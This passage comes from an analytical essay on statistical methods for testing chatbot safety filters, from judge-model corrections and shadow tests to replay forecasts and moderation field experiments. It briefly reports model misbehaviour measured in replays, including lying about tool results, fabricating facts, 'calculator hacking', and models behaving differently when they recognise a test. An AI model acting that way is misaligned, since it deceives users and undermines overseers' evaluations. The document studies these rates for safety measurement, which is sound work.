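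The triggered group is also unlike the general public. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example in which one group is half the size of another among all users but a tenth of its size among triggered users, because its members trigger less often. The users who trigger a safety filter might include many nurses, novelists and security engineers. They suit an estimate of the filter's effect on current traffic, but the result may not hold if the company later offers the product to schools.

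### Using what users did before the test

Another way to reduce noise is to adjust for differences that existed before the experiment. The standard method is CUPED, short for "Controlled-experiment Using Pre-experiment Data". If one arm happened to receive more frequent visitors, CUPED subtracts part of that head start:

adjusted difference = measured difference − θ × difference before the test

The θ that minimizes the variance is the covariance of the two differences divided by the variance of the earlier difference. The fraction of variance removed is then the square of their correlation. If this month's visits have a correlation of 0.7 with last month's, CUPED removes 49% of the variance, so the company needs about half as many users.

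CUPED removes very little of the variance in rare harms. Suppose 1% of users each have a 5% chance of receiving a harmful answer during the test, and everyone else has a 0.05% chance. Even if the company knew who was in the risky group, the adjustment would remove only 2.4% of the variance, because few risky users would receive a harmful answer and which ones did would be a matter of chance. If the company knew only who had received a harmful answer in an equally long period before the test, the adjustment would remove about 0.06%. CUPED is therefore worth using for return visits, and perhaps for refusals among heavy users, but it can't make up for having too few users in a test of rare harms.

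### Labelling more of the risky conversations

A company that wants the overall harm rate, not just the difference between two thresholds, must also label conversations outside the band. It can do this with fewer labels by sampling high-scoring conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. If reviewers see one in 2 of the high-scoring conversations and one in 198 of the rest, each harmful answer counts as 2 in the first group and 198 in the second.

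The table shows an invented case with 1,000,000 conversations and 100 harmful answers. Of the harmful answers, 90 are in the 10,000 conversations with high scores and 10 are in the other 990,000. The company can afford 10,000 labels.

| High scores labelled | Low scores labelled | Harmful answers found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (plain random sample) | 9,900 | 1 | 99 |
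| 5,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 45 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 89 | 315 |

All three methods give the right total on average. The even split has less than half the standard error of the plain random sample, which would need about 46,000 labels to match it. The third method finds the most harmful answers but gives by far the worst estimates. Its estimate is nearly always about 90, but about once in 1,000 attempts a reviewer finds a harmful answer among those with low scores, and that one answer counts as 9,900.

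Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In the paper's simulations, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than proportional sampling did. Making the scores less accurate widened the intervals, but the estimates stayed correct. This matters for filter tests because the classifier that supplies the scores may itself be changing.

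Reviewing high-scoring conversations can reveal a lot about the harm a classifier detects, but almost nothing about the harm it misses. With the even split, reviewers will usually find no harmful answers among the 5,000 low-scoring conversations they check. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with almost 600 harmful answers among all 990,000 low-scoring conversations, six times the true total.

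### When a proxy can replace the outcome

A proxy outcome is something cheap or quick to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Pinterest. The company sorts content into buckets by classifier score and uses a labelled sample to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to an unwanted category. It can then estimate the category's prevalence in any experiment using only the number of views in each bucket. In about 300 checks, the proxy's 95% interval contained the estimate from labels 92% of the time.

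One of those checks was an experiment much like a filter test, in which Pinterest removed content that scored above a threshold. The proxy showed falls of 27% in one category and 36% in another, while labels showed 19% and 24%. Xu and colleagues count this as agreement in direction and size, but the proxy overstated the benefit both times. Chance may explain part of the gap, though overstatement would be expected when a filter acts on the same score that the proxy uses. The proxy also assumes that content with a given score is equally likely to be bad in both arms. That assumption fails when a chatbot user rephrases a blocked request, because the new wording lowers the score without making the answer less harmful.

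A proxy can also work for one type of change and fail for another. For example, a rise in the number of blocks suggests more harmful text after a change of model, but not after a tightening of the threshold. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a proxy has to be validated on past experiments of the same type, to check that changes in the proxy predict changes in the outcome. A correlation among individual users or conversations doesn't establish this. Pooling experiments of different types can also create a false relationship. In one constructed example, the proxy was useless within each of two types of change, yet the squared correlation was 0.81 when the two were pooled.

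Proxies can work well when a company has many comparable experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared short-term predictions at Netflix with results after two months. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The proxy was less reliable for launch decisions. Of the launches it supported, 79% were also supported by the two-month results, and it identified 65% of the launches that those results supported. Jeunen and Ustimenko combined short-term measures into a proxy that needed as little as 12% of the original sample. They warn about sign errors, in which a proxy points with high confidence to the worse version.

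*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) looks for such errors by checking each proxy against experiments whose outcome is already known. A company will have few of these experiments for rare harms, because the outcome is hard to measure. It could still use a proxy to stop an experiment early, since a mistake would only cause a delay, but approving a looser filter based on a proxy would be much riskier.

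### A judge model that is 99% right about harmless conversations

The calculations so far assume correct labels. In practice, a judge model assigns most of them, and its mistakes can outnumber the harmful answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it passes.

In 100,000 conversations with 10 harmful answers, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 9 of the harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless conversations. If a new filter halves the number of harmful answers, the flags fall from about 1,009 to 1,004. Detecting that change would take 79 million conversations per arm, compared with 471,000 if the labels were perfect.

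The same judge works well inside the score band from the earlier example, because harmful answers are common there.

| Conversations judged | True harm rate | Rate flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| Band, looser arm | 5% | 5.45% | 83% |
| Band, stricter arm | 1% | 1.89% | 48% |

With this judge, the triggered test needs about 430 band conversations per arm instead of 280. Triggered analysis makes an ordinary judge good enough, which may be the best reason to use it.

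### Correcting the judge's errors

If the company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate in the looser arm's band is (0.0545 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 5%. For all traffic, it is (0.010089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 10 per 100,000. Both are correct, but the second depends on knowing the specificity extremely precisely. If the company believes it is 99% and it is really 98.9%, the corrected rate comes out at 122 per 100,000. Checking the judge on 10,000 harmless conversations would leave a standard error of about 110 per 100,000 in the corrected rate, more than ten times the harm rate.

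*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It also gives a method for deciding how many harmful and harmless examples people should label. When harm is rare, almost all the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so most of the human labels should go to harmless conversations. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured harm rate. By that standard, a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 would need correcting even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations (99.999% specificity).

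In another method, prediction-powered inference, the judge labels many conversations, people label a small random sample, and the company subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 490 of 9,000 band conversations, or 5.4%. In another 1,000, it flags 55 and people find 50 harmful. The judge's rate is too high by 0.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.9%. Its standard error is about 0.45 points, compared with 0.69 from the 1,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision with only human labels would take about 2,350 of them.

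Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the older Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen because it stays correct when the human-labelled sample has a different mix of harmful and harmless cases from the test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In a live experiment, the company can draw the human-labelled sample at random from each arm, so that advantage matters less and prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice.

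Neither method helps much when only 10 answers per 100,000 are harmful. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets, but here it would give the judge almost none, reducing the variance by less than 1% compared with human labels alone. The judge is more useful as a screen. People review all roughly 1,009 flagged conversations, which removes the false alarms and finds 9 of the 10 harmful answers. They also check a random sample of the rest, although the rule of three limits how much that can show.

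### When the judge treats the arms differently

A judge's errors shrink the measured difference between arms if the error rates are the same in both, but can reverse it if the rates differ. In an example from Schultzberg, a new version improves the share of good answers by 2.0 percentage points, but the judge recognizes good answers 3 points less often in the new arm, so the test measures a loss of 0.25 points. A larger sample would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. This can happen whether the judge scores stored prompts or live traffic.

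Safety tests are vulnerable to this problem because a change may alter the style of answers as well as their content. If one arm's system prompt makes the model add warnings, a judge might label a dangerous answer safe because it sounds responsible. The company would then measure less harm in that arm even though the answers had only become more hedged.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can fail in the same way if the company measures the judge's errors on one model and uses them to correct the results for another. In a test on biology questions, this produced a confident result with the wrong sign. Fiedler suggests calculating Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model. For one judge, it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A gap this large is a good reason not to use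 the same correction for both models. When harm is rare, even a judge with a high J can produce mostly false alarms. The judge that produced 1,000 false alarms for every 9 real cases has a J of 0.89.

Some judges also miss most of the failures they are supposed to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transactional AI agents that detected about 20% of the types of failure. In one set of conversations, it reported no failures. No correction can recover the true rate from that count, because multiplying zero by five still gives zero.

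A content filter may even block the judge from labeling some conversations. *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react to refusals, used an OpenAI model to label conversations, and OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the requests. The study used a second, openly available classifier for those conversations, and repeated its main analysis using only that classifier. A company measuring harm should do something similar, because dropping the rejected conversations could remove the worst ones.

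### What would the blocked requests have led to?

Even a perfect judge can't label an answer that the filter prevented. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: the decision a company wants to evaluate also determines which outcomes it sees. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Similarly, a chatbot company can read a blocked request but doesn't know whether the model would have declined it anyway, or what the user would have asked next.

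A randomized test of two thresholds shows what happens when requests that score between them are answered, because the looser arm answers requests that the stricter arm blocks. Requests that both arms block still have no observed outcomes, so the experiment won't detect errors among them, such as the classifier wrongly blocking every question about one medicine.

A payment company can let through a small random share of the transactions it would normally decline, then see which turn out to be fraudulent. A chatbot company could likewise release, say, 1% of blocked requests at random and count each one 100 times. In the first section, the threshold of 0.8 blocked 270 conversations per 100,000, of which 70 would have ended in a harmful answer. In 10 million conversations, the company would release about 270 of the 27,000 blocked ones. It could then estimate that 26% of blocks were correct,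 give or take about 5 percentage points.

Companies that approve product changes based on a proxy alone stop learning whether the proxy still works for those changes. Schultzberg recommends the same remedy for them, which is to send a random share of those changes to a real experiment.

The test in this example deliberately delivers about 70 harmful answers. Whether that is fair to the people affected is a separate question. A company can reduce the number by releasing more requests just above the threshold and fewer at higher scores, then weighting the results to correct for the unequal release rates. It should also draw the lottery once per user rather than once per request, because someone who tried 100 times with a separate 1% chance each time would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

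A payment company can limit each transaction and refund the victim, but an AI company can't recall instructions for making a pathogen and may never find out who used them. The release rate for such requests should be zero, so no weighting can recover the missing outcomes. The company has to rely on expert review of the blocked requests and on red-team tests, and it won't know exactly how many of its blocks were necessary.

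## What can be learned without changing what users see?

To find out how its model would have answered a blocked request, a company can generate the answer without showing it to anyone. Shadow tests and replay both use this method and can measure how often a new filter would block requests or a new model would give harmful answers. Neither can show how people react to a refusal. To learn that, a company has to search its logs for users who made nearly the same request but were treated differently.

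### Two filters on the same requests

A shadow test, like the one Anthropic ran on its 2026 weapons filter, gives the company two decisions about every request, which it can then analyze as pairs. The test requires some extra computing.

The table below gives invented results for 100,000 conversations.

| | New filter blocks | New filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter blocks | 250 | 20 |
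| Current filter allows | 50 | 99,680 |

The current filter blocks 270 conversations and the new one blocks 300. An A/B test would need about 496,000 conversations in each arm to detect a difference of this size with 80% power. A shadow test avoids chance differences between two groups of people, and only the 70 conversations on which the filters disagree matter for deciding which is stricter. The company can apply the coin-flip test for small counts to these disagreements. For the same power, this test needs about 61,000 conversations in total, including about 43 disagreements.

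The more often the two filters agree, the fewer conversations the shadow test needs compared with the A/B test. If they blocked entirely different requests, the shadow test would need about as many conversations as one arm of the A/B test. If they differ only in their threshold, every request they disagree on is one that only the lower-threshold filter blocks. A significance test is then pointless, because the company already knows which filter blocks more. It needs to learn how many of the extra blocks are correct.

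Reviewers can compare the two filters by reading only the requests on which they disagree. Users received answers to the 50 requests that only the new filter blocks, so reviewers can check how many of those answers were harmful. For the 20 that only the current filter blocks, the company can have the model write the missing answers privately. It can do the same for the 250 that both filters block, including requests about pathogens, whose answers it could never release to users at random. These private answers recover some of the information lost by blocking, because they show whether the model would have declined anyway. The company would have to guard them, since some could contain usable instructions.

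Pairing works less well when the new version is a model or a system prompt, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At the highest temperature, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. Some differences in labels between two system prompts will therefore be noise. A company can measure that noise by running the current version twice on the same requests and counting how often the labels differ.

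Microsoft lists computing cost, speed and content-filter rates among the things a shadow test can measure. The test can't measure how users would react to the new filter's decisions, so the messages that follow a disagreement between the two filters are hard to interpret. A careful analysis would count each conversation only up to the first message where the filters disagree and treat the rest as unknown.

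### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A shadow test has to wait for live traffic. A replay doesn't, so a company can repeat it whenever it changes something. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
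2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important ones to the list, fix the judge model's instructions for every category, and use the measured rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

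The last step is especially valuable because few safety tests produce a number that anyone can check later. Replay also reduces the risk that the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations as real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of standard evaluations.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked the eleven categories of disallowed content and unsafe responses to distress mentioned earlier, plus nine others, mostly forms of dishonesty such as inventing a tool's results. None of the 20 was over-refusal. OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a model, which is plausible, but the published accuracy figures cover only misbehavior, so a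 company that wanted to forecast wrongful refusals would have to check the accuracy of those forecasts itself.

OpenAI replayed conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information automatically. It left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from developers and the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy but could bias the harm rate. For example, people with embarrassing or incriminating questions may be more likely to use Temporary Chats.

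### How good were the forecasts?

For nine kinds of harmful content, the researchers compared replay with an older method, a set of difficult prompts that had made previous models misbehave. Across three model releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

This is encouraging but based on few cases. Replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. This split has a p-value of 0.06 by the coin-flip test. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no bad answers from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction.

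For the 14 smaller changes, replay predicted the direction correctly in 8 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 9, so neither did much better than guessing. The smaller changes are more relevant to a company adjusting a refusal threshold, which may change harm by only 10% or 20%. Part of the problem is sample size. A harm with a rate of 10 per 100,000 conversations occurs about 20 times in 200,000, and chance can easily hide a small change in that number.

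A forecast that takes far less work than replay is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed by less. A company can't use that distinction when it makes its decision, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

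The table shows six of the forecasts, per 100,000 answers. I have chosen them to include both good and bad ones.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
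| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates if the simulated conditions matched the live product, but it didn't. The mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the live system's, and say they have since fixed this.

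A company replaying traffic through a new filter can run the same check by first replaying traffic through the current one. If the current filter blocks 0.2% of requests in production but 0.1% in the replay, the company should find the fault before trusting any forecast for the new filter.

Even a perfect simulation would probably miss events far rarer than OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The researchers suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the uneven sample, but this helps only if the company knows which conversations are risky.

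OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, regenerating the last answers in recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce forbidden content. Agents are harder to replay because an untested model could delete files or send messages on a live system, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehavior. OpenAI cautions that this does not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

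### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the company also tested replay on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Replay with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

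The forecasts are surprisingly accurate given that they rely on WildChat conversations, which people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. But the accuracy of individual forecasts varies a lot. Sheahan and Carroll, who tested five models, found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat contains few long tasks of that kind. An outsider could use this method to distinguish a rate of 1 per 100,000 from a rate of 100 per 100,000, but not to choose between two thresholds whose harm rates differ by a fifth.

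### When the same request gets two different answers

A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so it may refuse a request from one user and answer the same request from another. *RAW* treats this variation as a natural experiment, in which something other than a researcher assigns people to different treatments almost at random. The study is partly aimed at companies that build products on another firm's model. They can't change how readily that model refuses, so they can't run an A/B test on it, but they have their users' conversations, which cost about 30 cents per 1,000 to label.

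The study recorded whether the model refused the opening request in each conversation and whether the user then sent another message. It included only conversations whose opening request had at least a slight risk score, because refusals of other requests are rare. People who make risky requests often leave early whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused and answered users would be misleading. For the model Koala-13B, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message in the simple comparison, and 3 points less likely after adjustment.

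One of the two main ways the study adjusted for this was matching, which pairs each refused request with an answered one that has almost the same meaning and risk score. In one case, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of an animated series in which one character hypnotizes another. The model refused nine times and answered once.

Matching discards every request without a close partner, so the main results use weighting instead. A statistical model estimates how likely each user would have been to continue if the chatbot had answered. One of the nine refused users had an estimated 29% chance of continuing but didn't, which counts as a loss of 0.29. The study then corrects these estimates using people who got answers, giving more weight to those whose requests the chatbot would usually refuse. If it refuses a certain kind of request 80% of the time, each answered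 request of that kind gets a weight of 4 because it represents four refused ones.

The study covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen of the resulting estimates were judged precise enough to interpret. The conversations came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public site where people could try different models. Some of the WildChat samples consist only of risky requests.

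| Model | Conversations | Change in share of users who continue (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
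| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama-13B | LMSYS | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

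Seven of the estimates show a clear loss, from about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six show no clear effect, but they differ greatly in how large a loss they rule out. A loss of even one point is unlikely for GPT-4.1-mini, while the loss for GPT-4o-mini on risky requests could be more than 11 points. The GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate is very uncertain because a few persistent people contributed many of the conversations. Allowing for this made its standard error 6.55 times larger (a design effect of about 43).

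Users who send another message after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tricks such as role-play. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check it often then gave the answer it had refused to give. A company that counted all these users as retained would underestimate how much its refusals annoy them, and it might miss that some of them got the harmful answer anyway.

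### Were the refusals really accidental?

The results depend on the assumption that, among requests with the same content and risk score, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user leaves. This assumption could fail if, for example, the model reacts to signs of a jailbreak that the content measure misses, and people who attempt jailbreaks are unusually persistent.

Larsen's experiment suggests that chance decides only a minority of refusals. Even at the highest temperature, at least three quarters of the harmful prompts got the same label all five times. The judge's mistakes can explain some of the variation that did occur, since 5% to 12% of prompts changed label even at temperature zero, where the model should give the same response each time. These were small models and openly harmful prompts, so borderline requests to a commercial chatbot may vary more. But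 refusals were also largely predictable in the data in *RAW*. In the nine WildChat samples, a statistical model using only the opening request and its risk score could tell a randomly chosen refused request from a randomly chosen answered one about 90% of the time. The assumption can still hold when refusals are this predictable, but the estimates then depend more on the statistical model and less on chance variation in refusals.

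Many of the matched pairs were also probably one person making the same request twice, since 77% to 84% of the pairs in the three largest samples came from the same internet address. Someone who gets a refusal and pastes the request into a new chat counts as having left the first conversation, even though they are still using the product, which could make the loss look larger than it is. When the study matched only requests from different addresses, the loss for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo grew from 12 points to 28. The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the requests in these pairs were less alike and a person who opened a new chat would still count as having left.

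The study also calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn its results. For four of the seven clear losses, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within a pair, under at least one method of matching. That would be a strong influence, but the other three losses are less secure. When a different judge model labelled the refusals, Vicuna-13B's loss fell from 7 points to 2, which was not statistically clear.

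I think there is good evidence that refusals by the three GPT-4 versions made people more likely to abandon a conversation, because the effect appears under both judges and several methods. The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimates also come from enthusiasts using older models on research sites, and they measure whether people continued a conversation, not whether they came back the next week. *RAW* recommends an A/B test, where one is possible, for measuring effects on a whole population.

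### Requests just above and below the threshold

Chance refusals are little use for studying an input classifier, because it normally gives the same request the same score. However, its threshold creates a different natural experiment. If a filter blocks requests that score above 0.8, a request that scores 0.81 is probably very similar to one that scores 0.79, but only the second reaches the model. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below the threshold.

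Suppose 60% of users whose requests score just below 0.8 return the following week, compared with 57% of those just above. If the return rate changes smoothly at other scores, the drop of 3 percentage points is the estimated effect of being blocked. To measure the drop, the company fits one line to the return rates just below the threshold and another to those just above, then takes the gap between the lines at 0.8. This takes about four times as many users as a simple comparison of two groups, but the company doesn't have to change its product.

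The design fails if users can choose which side of the threshold they land on. People who reword a blocked request until it passes will end up just below 0.8, and they are more determined than average. The company should therefore use only each person's first request near the threshold. It should also check that the number of requests doesn't jump at 0.8, and that nothing else changes there, such as the user getting a warning or being switched to another model. Researchers have used the same design to study moderation on social media.

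Answers to requests just below the threshold also give a reasonable idea of what the filter prevents just above it. If 3% of the answers to requests scoring 0.79 are harmful, the model would probably have given harmful answers to about 3% of those scoring 0.81. Neither estimate is reliable far from the threshold. A request that scores 0.99 may come from a very different kind of person, and the company has no similar answered requests to compare it with.

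The table summarizes which questions each method can answer.

| Question | Shadow test | Replay | Chance refusals | Threshold comparison | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many requests would a new filter block? | Yes | Yes, for past traffic | No | No | Yes |
| How often would a new model's next answer be harmful? | Yes, unless very rare | Roughly, unless very rare | No | No | Yes, with enough users |
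| Do refusals make people leave a conversation? | No | No | Yes, if the refusals are partly accidental | Yes, near the current threshold | Yes |
| Do refusals stop people returning next week? | No | No | Not in *RAW* | Yes, near the current threshold | Yes |
| How will users adapt to a filter they have never met? | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the test runs long enough |

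## What have field experiments on content moderation found?

Social media companies have let researchers publish the kind of experiments that AI companies have kept private, if they run them at all. Social media filters work much like a chatbot's. A classifier scores each post, and the platform questions, hides or deletes posts that score above a threshold. In the published studies, people wrote offensive material less often when the platform stopped them or deleted what they had written. Hiding posts from readers had less consistent effects, and in one trial it worsened readers' mental health.

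### Asking people to reconsider

In early 2021 Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone tried to send a reply that a classifier judged offensive. The user could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The six-week experiment included 219,052 people (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, *Reconsidering Tweets*, 2021). Twitter randomly assigned each person the first time they wrote such a reply, so the test covered only people the prompt could affect, as in triggered analysis.

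Users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 9% fewer. Their total number of replies was 1.3% higher, with an interval from 1% lower to 4% higher, so the prompt doesn't seem to have made people reply less.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers read 100 of the edited replies and found that only 37 had become less offensive. In another 18, the user had disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. The classifier that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so any disguised insult it missed would look like an improvement. But disguised replies made up only about 4% of those prompted. Even if the classifier missed them all, they would explain only about a fifth of the measured fall.

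People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share after that. However, they also began to write fewer offensive drafts. The prompt group had 12.9% fewer people who wrote at least five. The experiment didn't test whether this change would last if Twitter removed the prompt.

Twitter's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the ethics of the experiment. All three researchers worked for the company at the time.

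Reddit has tested a feature called Post Guidance, which lets volunteer community moderators write rules that warn users, or stop them from posting, while they are drafting. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 33 communities whose moderators had opted in. Reddit randomly assigned 97,616 people when they started a draft, and the researchers followed each for 28 days.

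People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours (p = 0.03, which implies an interval from roughly 0.6% to 11%). Reddit's automatic moderation tool removed 35% fewer of their posts. They were active on 1.4% fewer days, but this difference was not quite significant and is compatible with anything from a 3% loss to almost no change.

Many of these rules concern form, such as requiring a title to end with a question mark, so the trial is better evidence about over-refusal than about harm. It suggests that people can often fix a blocked message if they learn immediately what is wrong with it. A chatbot that blocks a harmless question because of its wording could likewise tell the user what is wrong right away, but an equally precise explanation for a dangerous request would show an attacker what to change.

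### Deleting comments or hiding them

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied Facebook without randomizing users. They explain that leaving some users unmoderated would expose other people to harmful comments, and that malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied a debating forum on Reddit and also rejected random removals on practical and ethical grounds.

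The Facebook researchers instead compared comments that scored just above and just below a threshold. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they chose to view all comments. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. The de-identified data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million US adults in summer 2022.

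User reports and other systems could also cause or prevent a deletion, so the researchers divided the jump in later behavior at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised that chance by 50 percentage points and later violations fell by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per person.

The table shows the estimated change per person, with 95% intervals, for people who had not recently broken the rules.

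| Action on the first comment | Follow-up | Later comments hidden or deleted | All later posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, with a warning | 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Deleted, with a warning | 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
| Hidden | 7 days | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| Hidden | 28 days | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | −0.4 (−6.1 to 5.4) |

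People just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the following week. Deletion therefore cut violations by about half and commenting by about a third. Some of the fall in violations must have come from people writing less.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the improvement in behavior lasted while the drop in activity faded. I find the evidence for both claims weaker than this suggests. The counts are cumulative, and more than half of the four-week fall in violations had appeared after one week, so people may have behaved much better for a week and only slightly better afterwards. The uncertainty interval for the four-week change in activity is so wide that it includes a loss twice as large as the one in the first week.

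In threads with no more than 20 earlier comments, deletion also led to about 0.9 fewer violations by other participants (interval 0.2 to 1.5). There was no clear effect on other participants in longer threads. One threat can provoke several more, so counting deletions may understate the harm that early removal prevents.

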